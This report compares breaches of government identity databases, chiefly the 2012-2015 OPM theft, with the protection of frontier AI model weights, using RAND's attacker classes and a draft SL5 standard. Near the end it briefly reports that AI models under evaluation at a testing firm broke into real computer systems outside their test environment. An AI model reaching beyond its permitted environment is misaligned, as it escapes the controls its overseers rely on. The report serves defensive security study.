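# What breaches of government identity databases teach about protecting frontier AI model weights

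## Identity databases, model weights and the levels of attacker

An identity database is a government store of records that establish who people are. Examples include population registers, voter rolls, ID card systems and security clearance files. Since governments moved these records onto networked computers, intruders and dishonest employees have repeatedly copied them in bulk, in some cases for a foreign government. The official inquiries that followed are unusually public, and they describe how the thieves got in, how long they went unnoticed and why repairs failed.

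AI companies now hold model weights, which foreign governments may want as much as identity databases. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run it. The main concern is frontier models, those at least as capable as the best of their time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the US research organisation RAND, cites only one publicly known irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two. Governments have lost far more identity databases than that. AI companies could learn from those losses, but how much depends on what identity databases and model weights have in common.

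### What an identity database holds, and who wants it

The contents of an identity database depend on its purpose. A population register typically lists each person's name, date and place of birth, parents, address, marital status and citizenship. A voter roll often holds little more than names, addresses and polling districts. An ID card system adds a photograph and frequently fingerprints. Aadhaar, India's national identity number scheme, also stores iris scans. Security clearance files, which governments compile on people before trusting them with secrets, are the most intimate. They cover old jobs and addresses, relatives, foreign friends, debts, drug use and the names of acquaintances who can vouch for the applicant.

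Most of these databases are useful only because people consult them constantly. Police officers look up drivers, border guards check passports, and tax offices and hospitals confirm people's identities. In many countries, banks and telephone companies also verify new customers against the national register. A large register may therefore have many thousands of authorised users in offices its owner does not run. All of them need to read unencrypted records, so the owner cannot protect the register just by closing off access.

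A foreign intelligence service can use a copy of an identity database to recruit agents and spot spies. A clearance file shows which official is in debt, has something to hide or has a brother living within the service's reach. An officer who poses as a diplomat may be missing from the diplomats' personnel records, and fingerprints on file can expose a traveller who uses a false name. The theft of US personnel and security clearance files between 2012 and 2015 raised both fears. Governments can also use addresses and family ties to pursue exiles abroad. Each stolen database becomes more useful when combined with others, since a name in one can be matched to a travel record or bank account in another.

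### What model weights are, and what a thief can do with them

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many calculations and turns the result back into text. The weights determine what those calculations do. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. A frontier model's weights are stored in files that total terabytes, and producing them is expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

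During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of specialised chips, and the company saves copies to storage at intervals. RAND distinguished five settings in which the weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, use inside the company, public use through an online interface, and installation at another organisation that runs the model independently. In all five, the chips must hold the weights in usable form to compute with them.

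The largest difference between the two assets is that people who use an identity database need the records themselves, while people who use a model need its output rather than its weights. A customer who asks a chatbot a question receives text and never touches the weights, and most employees can work through an interface that does not let them copy the files. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives four examples of work that requires a system to access the weights directly: training, running the model, fine-tuning it (further training for a particular purpose) and studying its internal mechanisms.

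According to RAND, a thief who gets the weight files still needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. In 2024, the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Many employees know the architecture, and an attacker might infer it from the weights. With the computing power and architecture, the thief can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

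Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, compare the theft of weights with the theft of research ideas. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though it may then improve every model they build. Stolen weights can be used immediately, without further research, and can also reveal some of the methods that produced them. A developer can also imitate a stronger model without stealing anything from the servers, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

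### The vocabulary of a theft

Thefts of identity records and model weights follow much the same course. An outsider first has to get in, and the easy way is to use someone's credentials, which are the username, password, key or card that a system accepts as proof of who is logging in. Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful by requiring a second proof, such as a card or hardware key. An attacker without credentials can look for a flaw in the software. Attackers most prize a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and has not fixed when the attacker uses it.

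An insider can skip all of this. His access is authorised, and his offence lies in copying, selling or misusing what he reaches.

Once inside, an intruder finds what he came for and moves it out of the owner's systems, a step called exfiltration. Dwell time is the time between the intruder's entry and the owner's discovery of him. If he finishes exfiltration within that time, the owner learns of the theft too late to stop it.

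### RAND's five classes of attacker

The protection a system needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to thwart the attack class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales unchanged in 2026.

| Class | Kind of operation | People, time and budget | Matching security level |
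|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and far more access | SL3: likely stops them |
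| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people from various professions, a year, up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: might plausibly claim to stop most |

The classes describe operations, so one government can appear in two rows. RAND estimated that the top states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserved OC5 for the few operations those states care about most. Operations by a state-level attacker, meaning a government's hacking or intelligence service or a group working for one, fall under OC4 or OC5.

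The budgets somewhat understate what a state can bring to an attack, because they count only spending on the operation itself. A state can also draw on infrastructure, intercepted communications and legal cover that it has already paid for. RAND made the same point about software flaws. An outsider might price a new way into a web browser at $500,000, but an intelligence service that already has one can reuse it at very little cost.

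OC3 covers attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher and a criminal gang. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either costs about the same, but the measures only partly overlap. A company could therefore be strong against one and weak against the other, and a single number would not show the difference.

RAND based the levels on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and on published evidence of real attacks. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements that nobody has calibrated against a known rate of successful attacks. *Securing AI Model Weights* also does not assign a probability to "likely". *Evaluating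 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' published safety commitments, makes a similar criticism of one company that promised security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", and asks for a probability instead.

Even so, the scale has become the common measure. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, and its sources placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputes how the reviews were characterised.

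### SL5 and its draft standard

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible with the technology then available, and expected companies to need the national security community's help to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort, began in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology. It wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its participants include security staff from AI companies, former government officials, chip makers and data centre operators. The task force's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, puts the number of participants at about 50, but Thiergart and colleagues report 100 people on the technical side alone.

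Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026 as version 0.1, is a first draft of what SL5 would require. It mainly lists what SL5 would add to or change in the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The group began with the requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those on buildings, hardware and staff vetting. The draft is not binding, and its acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this does not mean they endorse it.

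Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker in RAND's OC5 category, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research. They argue that such a company would earn more by using its best model internally than by renting it to customers, and that rival states would have strong reasons to steal the model. Internal use would also make the model easier to isolate, because RAND had named constant online availability as one of the main obstacles to isolation, and a model that serves only its owner's researchers does not have to be online.

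A weight enclave is an isolated part of a data centre, and only systems inside it may handle the protected weights. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Two-party authorisation requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action.

### When a lesson carries over

A breach offers a lesson for protecting model weights only if the weights, and the companies that hold them, share the cause of the failure. Judging this requires first naming the cause as specifically as the evidence allows. A vague cause such as "poor security" applies to nearly every victim and doesn't help anyone decide what to change.

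In Norland, an invented country, the law requires the election commission to give each political party a copy of the voter roll. An engineer at one party leaves her job and nobody cancels her password. A year later a foreign intelligence service buys that password from a criminal, logs in to the party's server and downloads the roll.

Forgotten passwords are a risk for AI companies too, because engineers leave and their accounts can stay active after their contracts end. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts about the theft of AI research secrets, and those experts rated exposed credentials and former employees as routes that even OC1 attackers could use.

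No equivalent of the copying law makes an AI company hand its weights to outsiders. But the thieves went to the party's server because it was easier than the commission's, and RAND also lists less secure copies among the ways to reach weights. An AI company should therefore expect attackers to look for less secure copies. Unlike Norland's commission, it can decline to make such a copy, but it gives up that option if it lets a customer run the model on the customer's own premises.

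The download needs to be assessed separately from the break-in. A voter roll fits on a memory stick, and a thief can download it in an evening. A stolen password at an AI company might let the same thief in but leave him with terabytes still to move.

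## The theft of US personnel and security clearance files, 2012 to 2015

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) handles human resources for the federal government. In the early 2010s it also managed the background checks behind security clearances for most agencies, so it held both the civil service's personnel records and the far more revealing clearance files. Intruders copied both in 2014 and took millions of fingerprints in 2015. Congress then investigated for a year, subpoenaing documents and questioning the engineers who had responded to the intrusion, which is why the public record of the theft is so detailed.

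Most of the dates come from two chronologies. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) accompanied a 241-page report by the committee's Republican majority. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) was the first press report to describe the other, which bears the seals of OPM and the Department of Homeland Security. The two chronologies agree on the main events from spring 2014 onwards. The evidence for earlier events is thin because OPM kept few logs.

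### A warning from outside

OPM learned of the first intrusion from outside the agency. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2016), US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security team that helped agencies deal with intrusions, told OPM on 20 March 2014 that data was leaving its network. The House committee credits the tip to an unnamed third party. CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack* instead credits Einstein, the government's intrusion detection system, and describes suspicious streams of data leaving between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m.

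House investigators called this intruder Hacker X1. X1 took manuals and other technical documents about the systems that held the background investigations. These contained nothing about anyone's debts or drug use, but a witness who had worked on the response told the committee that they would help an attacker learn the layout of the systems, and that some might contain account names, machine names and network addresses.

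OPM began logging traffic in and out of its background investigation system only after it learned of the theft in March 2014, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). Nobody knows what else left the network before then, so every figure for the losses is a minimum. Investigators who examined malware in 2015 traced the earliest known access by any intruder to July 2012. The first evidence of activity connected with the stolen documents dates from November 2013. A committee staffer told Nextgov that for about 17 months the intruders could have accessed data without leaving any record that investigators could now read.

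### Whether to watch an intruder or expel him

OPM worked with the FBI, the National Security Agency and others to monitor X1's activity for about two months rather than expelling X1 immediately.

Defenders have good reasons to wait before removing an intruder. Someone who has had months inside a network may have planted several ways back in. If the defenders close only the one they have found, they reveal that they have seen him, and he can return by one they don't know about. By watching him, they can learn which accounts he uses, which machines he has infected and what he is looking for, and then shut everything at once, but he can keep working in the network while they watch.

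OPM may have lost the manuals because it waited. ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a summary by the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, and the House committee's chronology both date the theft to the period when OPM was monitoring X1. The committee's Republican chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said instead that the attackers already had their "roadmap" when US-CERT called, according to Dark Reading's *OPM breach two waves of attacks likely connected congressional probe concludes* (2016). If he was right, the decision to watch X1 did OPM much less harm. The timing matters because the House investigators believed that a later intruder may have used the manuals, as SecurityWeek reports.

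OPM stopped waiting because X1 was getting close to the background files and OPM saw it load keystroke loggers onto the workstations of several database administrators. A keystroke logger records whatever a person types, including passwords, and a database administrator's password can open the whole database. "The risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone," Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of information security operations, told the investigators.

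Chaffetz thought OPM should have acted immediately, if necessary by shutting the system down, according to Nextgov's *Chaffetz details where OPM went wrong, warns about future*. A shutdown would also have had drawbacks. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, had resisted an earlier recommendation to consider shutting down 11 systems that lacked a current and valid security authorisation. She said at a June 2015 hearing that retirees would have gone unpaid and the government could not have issued new clearances, as recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015).

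An AI company that finds an intruder near its weights would face the same choice, because the difficulty comes from not knowing what else he has planted, whatever data he is after. The company could stop work more freely, since pausing a research cluster is expensive but doesn't interrupt anyone's pension. It could also watch the intruder for longer if an egress limit kept him from taking the weights in the meantime. The limit would do little to protect manuals and passwords, though, because they are small.

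### The "Big Bang"

OPM and the Department of Homeland Security called their plan to remove X1 the "Big Bang". They chose the three-day weekend at the end of May 2014 for the operation, which the House committee dates to 27 May. Staff reset administrators' accounts, created new accounts for users whose accounts X1 had compromised, and took infected systems offline. On 28 May the joint response team concluded that X1 was gone.

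The team was apparently right about X1. But on 7 May another intruder, whom House investigators called Hacker X2, had logged in with the OPM credentials of an employee of KeyPoint Government Solutions, a background investigation contractor. X2 installed malware and created a backdoor, a hidden way into the network that bypasses the normal login. The "Big Bang" did not remove X2 from the network.

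The defenders had drawn up their list of accounts and machines by watching X1, so it contained only those X1 had used. X2 came in through a different account, which looked legitimate because a contractor needed to log in from outside. OPM had improved its monitoring since March, but the committee staffer told Nextgov that it still could not detect the malware X2 planted in May. At the time, 99 per cent of OPM's users needed only a password to log in.

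If OPM had made every user, including contractors, collect new credentials and a second proof of identity, it would have shut X2 out of the KeyPoint account without knowing that X2 existed, though it would still have had to find the backdoor. An AI company's purge should therefore cover everything that can reach the weights, whether or not anyone has seen an intruder there. A weight enclave would make this more practical, because far fewer accounts and machines would need replacing.

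The apparent success also affected what OPM told the public. In July 2014, after press reports of an intrusion, the agency acknowledged that someone had taken material but did not link the theft to the background investigation systems. It also said that no personal information had left the network, but X2 was copying the background files that same month.

### The second intruder's eleven months

In June 2014 X2 opened a remote desktop session, which lets a user operate one computer from another, and contacted sensitive servers that supported background investigations. The House committee took this as a sign that X2 had gained higher privileges and could move around the network. X2 had also put PlugX, a program that controls infected machines remotely, on one of OPM's key database servers. According to Dark Reading, by 23 June X2 had reached the mainframe that held the background files.

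The intruders began copying data on 3 July and continued into August. In late July they registered opmlearning.org, a domain that could pass for one of OPM's, and used it to send instructions to their malware.

In October the intruders moved on to an Interior Department data centre where OPM kept its personnel records, and on 15 December they copied the records of 4.2 million current and former employees. Sylvia Burns, Interior's chief information officer, testified at another hearing in June 2015, printed as the House Oversight Committee's *OPM* (2016), that the intruders had been able to reach the data centre's wider environment, but that investigators had found no evidence that they had taken anyone else's data. AI developers that keep weights in another company's data centre also depend on a network they do not fully control.

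The last known theft was of fingerprints, on or around 26 March 2015. The days in the table run from X2's login with the KeyPoint credentials.

| Date | Event | Days since X2's login |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2014 | X2 logs in with a KeyPoint employee's credentials | 0 |
| 27 May 2014 | The "Big Bang" expels X1 only | 20 |
| 23 June 2014 | X2 has reached the mainframe | 47 |
| 3 July 2014 | Copying of background files begins | 57 |
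| 15 December 2014 | X2 copies 4.2 million personnel records | 222 |
| 26 March 2015 | X2 takes fingerprints | 323 |
| 15 April 2015 | OPM discovers the intrusion | 343 |

X2 was therefore inside for 343 days before anyone noticed, 323 of them after the operation that OPM believed had cleared its network. It may have been there longer, because the House committee dates the first evidence of activity connected with the thefts of background and personnel files to December 2013, five months before the KeyPoint login. If that activity was also X2's, it went unnoticed for about 16 months.

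OPM's best chance to prevent the most damaging theft was in the 37 days between the "Big Bang" purge and the first copying of background files. If it had assumed that the purge missed something and searched the whole network again in June, it might have found X2 in time. By April 2015, 286 days after the copying started, OPM could do nothing to get the files back.

### Discovery through a false address

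In December 2014 OPM installed a tool that decrypts traffic on its network so that security staff can inspect it. On 15 April 2015 the staff noticed an unfamiliar security certificate in traffic to opmsecurity.org. OPM did not own this official-looking domain. Someone had registered it in April 2014 under the name Steve Rogers, the alter ego of Captain America.

Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer in OPM's security team, found malware that had been signalling to that address from two servers. It was disguised as a McAfee antivirus file, which revealed it because OPM did not use McAfee. Saulsbury's account is in a May 2016 letter from Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, to the leaders of the House intelligence committee. Cummings wrote it to settle a dispute over who had discovered the intrusion. A company called CyTech had said that it did so while demonstrating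 a product at OPM, but Cummings concluded that OPM's own team had found the intrusion five or six days earlier.

OPM then passed what it had found to US-CERT, which loaded the details into Einstein and within two days detected the intrusion at the Interior data centre. By 23 April US-CERT had found traces of the December theft in old records of network traffic. Chaffetz called Einstein "completely useless" against the OPM hacks because it detects only known intruders. Andy Ozment of the Department of Homeland Security replied that it had played a key role in finding the theft at Interior. Both descriptions fit, since Einstein had missed X2 for eleven months but helped to find the rest of the damage once OPM's engineers had worked out what to look for.

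OPM also installed a protection tool from the security company Cylance on about 13,000 machines, and Cylance's chief executive told Dark Reading that the tool found more than 2,000 pieces of malware. According to the official chronology, the intruders were out by 24 April. But a former Homeland Security official who had seen the chronology told FCW that it is easier to be sure about removing malware than about removing the people who planted it.

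### What the intruders took

The background investigation data covered 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for a background check, and the other 1.8 million were spouses or other members of applicants' households. The intruders also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million of the 21.5 million. Many people appear in both the background investigation data and the stolen personnel records, which covered 4.2 million people, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

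The files recorded applicants' debts, drug use, and whether they had sought help for a mental health condition. Some were about people who had applied for a federal job in the mid-1980s and had not been hired. The CIA later withdrew officers from Beijing, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Krebs on Security.

At the June 2015 hearing, Chaffetz asked why OPM kept background files on a connected network when nobody was investigating the applicant. He suggested isolating such files, which would have greatly reduced what X2 could reach. AI companies could similarly isolate the weights of older models and the copies saved during training from everyday systems once work on them has ended.

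In September 2016, Brian Krebs wrote on Krebs on Security that a source in the intelligence community had asked him whether intruders with so much access could have altered the files as well as copied them, for instance to grant a clearance to someone already working for them. Krebs had not heard a good answer. The same question would arise about model weights if an intruder had been able to change them as well as read them.

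### Whether OPM could have prevented it

*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee, blamed "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology". The first key finding in the committee's summary is that the breach "was preventable". The report argued that OPM should have required a second proof of identity long before, and that it was slow to adopt better security tools after March 2014. According to SecurityWeek, the report also found that OPM's leaders had ignored a recommendation from their own director of IT security operations to deploy the Cylance tool at that point. OPM's inspector general had been warning about weak security for years. The report's spending tables show that OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2015, less than any other agency listed.

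The argument about multi-factor authentication is the best supported. Ann Barron-DiCamillo, the director of US-CERT, testified that OPM's efforts to introduce it had "precluded continued access" by the intruder. ODNI also concluded that it would have blocked continued access. But it may not have kept the intruder out completely. The House staff date OPM's adoption of two-factor authentication for remote logins to early 2015, yet X2 stole the fingerprints in late March. Either OPM made the change after that theft, or X2 could still get in through the backdoor.

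"Preventable" is stronger than the staff's own reasoning supports. Elsewhere they concluded that basic controls and faster deployment of new tools could have significantly delayed the theft, potentially prevented it or significantly reduced the damage. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because an attacker willing to spend a year inside a network would probably have looked for another way in if the KeyPoint password had failed. Barron-DiCamillo also said that OPM's networks in May 2014 were "not unlike" those of similar agencies. On that evidence, the theft is a poor guide to how a well-defended organisation would fare against a state attacker.

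Archuleta resigned in July 2015, and Beth Cobert was OPM's acting director when the committee's report came out. In *Report on Cyber Intrusions at OPM*, Cobert (2016) wrote that the agency disagreed with many aspects of the committee's report, which did not "fully reflect where this agency stands today". She listed improvements, including multi-factor authentication for everyone who logged in, more cybersecurity staff and a single official in charge of information security. Most of her reply concerned OPM's condition in 2016, so it did little to answer the committee's criticisms of what the agency had done in 2014.

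In *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), the House Oversight Committee's Democrats disputed the allocation of blame, arguing that the majority had neglected the role of contractors. The attackers had stolen data from private companies as well as OPM, and had used a contractor's credentials to disguise their first movements through OPM's network. The Democrats considered the security requirements in government contracts inadequate. They also defended Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, who had resigned in February 2016 after repeated demands from Chaffetz. They noted that OPM had used tools she deployed to catch intruders whom nobody else, including the intelligence agencies, had detected.

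KeyPoint's chief executive, Eric Hess, testified that he had seen no evidence that the company was responsible, and that the employee whose credentials X2 used had been working on an OPM system rather than a KeyPoint one. US-CERT found malware on two KeyPoint computers in September 2014, but Hess said that it had not been working properly and that neither investigation had found signs of stolen personal data. That is weak reassurance, because Cummings said at the same hearing that KeyPoint apparently lacked the logs to show how much data had been taken. The official chronology lists the way X2 got the credentials as unknown. Krebs on Security reports that the intruders put malware on a KeyPoint web server on 5 June 2014, but X2 had first used the credentials four weeks earlier, so the malware cannot explain how X2 got them.

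Both parties' accounts can be true. OPM let an outside worker log in with only a password, and someone else obtained that password. Whether it leaked from KeyPoint's computers or from OPM's, OPM owned the files and was the one that could have required more than a password.

### The attribution to China

US officials and security researchers widely attributed the theft to hackers working for the Chinese government, which denied responsibility. The House report was more guarded, describing the March 2014 intrusion as "likely" the work of a group known as Axiom and the thefts discovered in April 2015 as "likely" the work of another, Deep Panda. Security companies had linked both groups to China. Federal News Network reports that the staff based these judgements on the malware and on similarities to earlier attacks that others had publicly attributed to the same groups. Chaffetz said that the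 attack came from overseas but that the report did not try to establish exactly who was behind it.

The committee also concluded that X1 and X2 were probably connected and possibly coordinated, although OPM had described the 2014 and 2015 breaches as unrelated. The committee's staff cited their shared target, similar methods and similar timing. This evidence is circumstantial and does not show whether X2 knew that OPM was busy watching X1.

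## How attackers first got in

Intruders have got into government identity databases by three ordinary routes. Some used real credentials that they had stolen or that staff had carelessly shared. Others exploited a badly written web page, or software whose owner had not installed an available fix. Still others came in through a supplier or partner whose access the owner trusted. The routes can overlap, as they did at OPM, where the intruder who copied the clearance files logged in with the password of a contractor's employee.

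### Passwords sent by email

A system that requires only a password will let in anyone who knows it. Attackers get passwords by buying them from criminals, luring people to fake login pages, infecting people's computers, or trying passwords that leaked from other websites. They also look for passwords that colleagues have sent each other.

In December 2025 an intruder got into email accounts at France's Interior Ministry. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, told parliament that staff had sometimes broken the rule against sending passwords by unencrypted email, and that the intruder had collected some of those passwords (Assemblée nationale, *Modernisation de l'État et cybersécurité*). According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, the intruder searched the mailboxes for application names and password-related words and found credentials for a portal to about 150 police applications. He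 entered seven of them, including the criminal records system and the wanted persons file, both of which Nuñez named in an interview (Euronews, 2025). Red Hot Cyber reports that 72 of about 19 million individual criminal records were involved.

The ministry responded by closing several accounts, tightening its handling of email and making two-factor login standard. A physical key would have helped most as the second factor, because employees can't email it to a colleague as they can a password. A code sent by text message is weaker, since the user can pass it on or type it into a fake login page.

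The cause of this breach also exists at AI companies, where engineers share credentials when they are in a hurry and sometimes leave them in code. Many companies also use single sign-on, in which one login opens many applications, as the French police portal did. Staff don't have to remember dozens of passwords, and the company can shut out a former employee in one step, but an attacker who takes over one login can reach every application it opens.

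### Web pages in front of a database

An attacker may not need a password if a public web page can reach the database. Many such pages put what a visitor types into a command, such as "find the person whose number is" followed by the typed text. If the page's code pastes that text straight into the command, a visitor can type something that ends the original command early and adds another, such as a request for every record. The database carries out both because nothing marks which part the visitor typed. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in. Programmers have known for decades that they can prevent it by sending the typed text separately, so that the database never treats it as a command.

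In 2019 an intruder reportedly used SQL injection against Bulgaria's tax authority, the National Revenue Agency. He came in through a little-used online service for value-added tax that had been running since 2012 and that the agency had reportedly never upgraded. On 15 July 2019 the media revealed the intrusion and the online publication of data about millions of people, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Cybercrime* (2023). *Key Takeaways from the Most Significant GDPR Personal Data Breaches* (Zahariev, Gindev and colleagues, 2025) reports that someone had also sent about 11 gigabytes of databases anonymously to news outlets. It counts 4,104,786 "active" Bulgarian and foreign citizens among the victims, while the law firm CMS gives a total of 6,074,140 people. Either figure exceeds half of Bulgaria's population at the time.

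Bulgarian institutions never settled how far the agency was to blame. The head of the data protection authority said that very little had been done to protect the information between 2006 and 2019, according to BTA's *Revenue Agency Faces Hefty Fine for Personal Data Leak* (2019), but he said this the day before his authority began its audit. The authority later fined the agency 5.1 million leva (about €2.6 million), and a court revoked the fine because the time limit had expired. Victims' compensation claims provide better evidence. In some of these cases, technical experts found that the agency had written adequate security rules but had not applied them effectively, as Zahariev and colleagues recount. The EU's Court of Justice had by then ruled that a successful attack does not by itself prove that an organisation's protection was inadequate, though the organisation must show that it was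 adequate.

The Philippine Commission on Elections, or Comelec, had suffered a larger breach in March 2016. Its website included Precinct Finder, a page where voters could look up their polling place. The database behind that page held 75,302,683 records, according to the National Privacy Commission's *Privacy Commission recommends criminal prosecution of Bautista over "Comeleak"*. That was more than the country's roughly 55 million voters because the database also included deactivated and disapproved registrations, according to Rappler.

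A voter using Precinct Finder needed little more than a precinct number, but the database behind it also held addresses, birthplaces, disabilities and the reasons for deactivating registrations. The same website held other databases, including one with nearly 900,000 personal records connected with a firearms ban. Comelec could have greatly reduced the damage by giving the page a separate copy with only the names, dates of birth and precincts it needed.

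Comelec said that three layers of firewalls and intrusion detection systems protected its network. The privacy commission found that two hacker groups exploited flaws in the website and its lookup pages, and that nobody at Comelec monitored the traffic as the data left, according to Biometric Update's *Philippines' NPC provides more insight into COMELEC breach ruling*. The commission also found that Comelec did not introduce the safeguards it described until after the breach. A firewall would have been of limited use anyway, because it has to let visitors reach public pages.

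The National Privacy Commission ruled that Comelec had broken the country's data privacy law and recommended that Comelec's chairman, Andres Bautista, be criminally prosecuted for gross negligence. It rejected the idea that an agency head may wait for the IT department to recommend protective measures. Bautista replied that the decision rested on a "misappreciation of several facts", Rappler reported. The Court of Appeals sided with the commission and in May 2022 declined to reverse its own ruling, according to The Manila Times (2022).

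People other than the hackers who boasted of the breach may also have used it. The privacy commission found that someone had taken data from the web server on 23 March 2016 through an IP address belonging to the country's National Bureau of Investigation. The commission asked the justice department to investigate further.

AI companies run public web pages too, and in July 2026 three outside researchers used one to break into OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that they worked for Hacktron, a small firm in India. They combined a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on and reached internal systems in under 72 hours, according to *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026). Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes them as saying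 they took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they also said they had reached OpenAI's internal code repository before telling the company about the flaws.

The accounts and code the researchers described are separate from the model weights, so the case is not evidence that the researchers could have stolen the weights. It does suggest that an AI company can have the same problem as in the Bulgarian breach, where a minor web page led to something valuable. A code repository can also help an intruder go further, because it shows how internal systems work and may contain forgotten passwords.

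Comelec's other mistake was putting more data behind a page than the page needed. An AI company that sells access to its model cannot simply put fewer weights behind its chatbot, because the model needs all of them to answer. It can, however, make sure the chatbot's only connection to the model carries only questions in and answers out. RAND considered weights easier to secure than a model's architecture partly because interfaces of this kind can protect them.

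### Outsiders with a key

Organisations give access to suppliers and partners whose work they need, and each supplier must then protect the access it holds. If the organisation is well defended, an attacker can compromise a supplier instead and get in with permissions the organisation granted.

France's national register of bank accounts, FICOBA, lists every account at a French bank, with the holder's identity and address. The tax authority, DGFiP, runs it and lets officials elsewhere in government consult it. From 28 January to 13 February 2026, someone searched it with the stolen credentials of one of those officials, according to DGFiP's public notice *Accès illégitimes au fichier national des comptes bancaires FICOBA* (2026). The intruder exposed details of 1.2 million of the register's roughly 300 million accounts, according to American Banker's *1.2 million French bank accounts exposed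 in breach*.

In its reply to a deputy, published in Assemblée nationale's *Piratage du FICOBA*, the finance ministry stresses that the intruder exploited no flaw in the application. The official worked for a different administration and had access under an arrangement for sharing information between ministries. The tax authority could therefore have lost the data even if its own software and staff had been secure. It could, however, have set stricter conditions for outside access, such as a second proof of identity or a limit on the number of searches. The ministry mentions a second login factor introduced in June 2025, but that was for taxpayers logging in to their own accounts.

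When the tax authority discovered the intrusion, it cut off all outside access to FICOBA. It had still not restored that access when the ministry replied in April 2026, so other parts of government went without the register for more than two months. By September the authority had admitted another breach, affecting several hundred thousand people and businesses. In the Assemblée nationale question *Graves failles de sécurité des systèmes d'information de la DGFiP*, the deputy Matthieu Bloch linked the repeated incidents to the misuse of authorised users' credentials and asked how widely the authority had introduced strong authentication, but his question does not establish how the later intruder got in.

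### Contractors, hosts and testers of AI

AI companies depend on outsiders at least as much as tax authorities do. Contractors write and grade training examples, cloud companies run the data centres, and specialist firms test new models for dangerous abilities before release.

Anthropic had a breach through a vendor in April 2026. It had restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 companies because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. Members of a private Discord group started using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. The group combined his access with a guess about where Anthropic had put the model. An earlier breach at another supplier, the AI training firm Mercor, helped them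 guess, because other hackers had stolen information there about Anthropic's past practices.

The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that they could use the model. There is no comparable evidence that they reached the weights. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had found no sign of access beyond the vendor's environment or of any effect on its core systems, but the company was still investigating when it said this.

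David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak was "bound to happen", since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also said that if a Discord group had got in, China already had too. The first claim follows from the number of users, but the second is a guess. Even if it is right, it means that China could use the model, not that it had a copy of its weights. Anthropic can cut off unauthorised users once it finds them, and it may be able to see what they asked before then.

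Competing AI companies may rely on the same testing firm, so an attacker who compromised that firm could look for a way into several of them. The security firm Irregular tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In 2026 all three companies had incidents in which a model under test broke into a real computer system. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left machines running Claude connected to the internet (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular's spokesperson described all three as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In these incidents the models reached outside the test environment, and nobody broke in to steal one.

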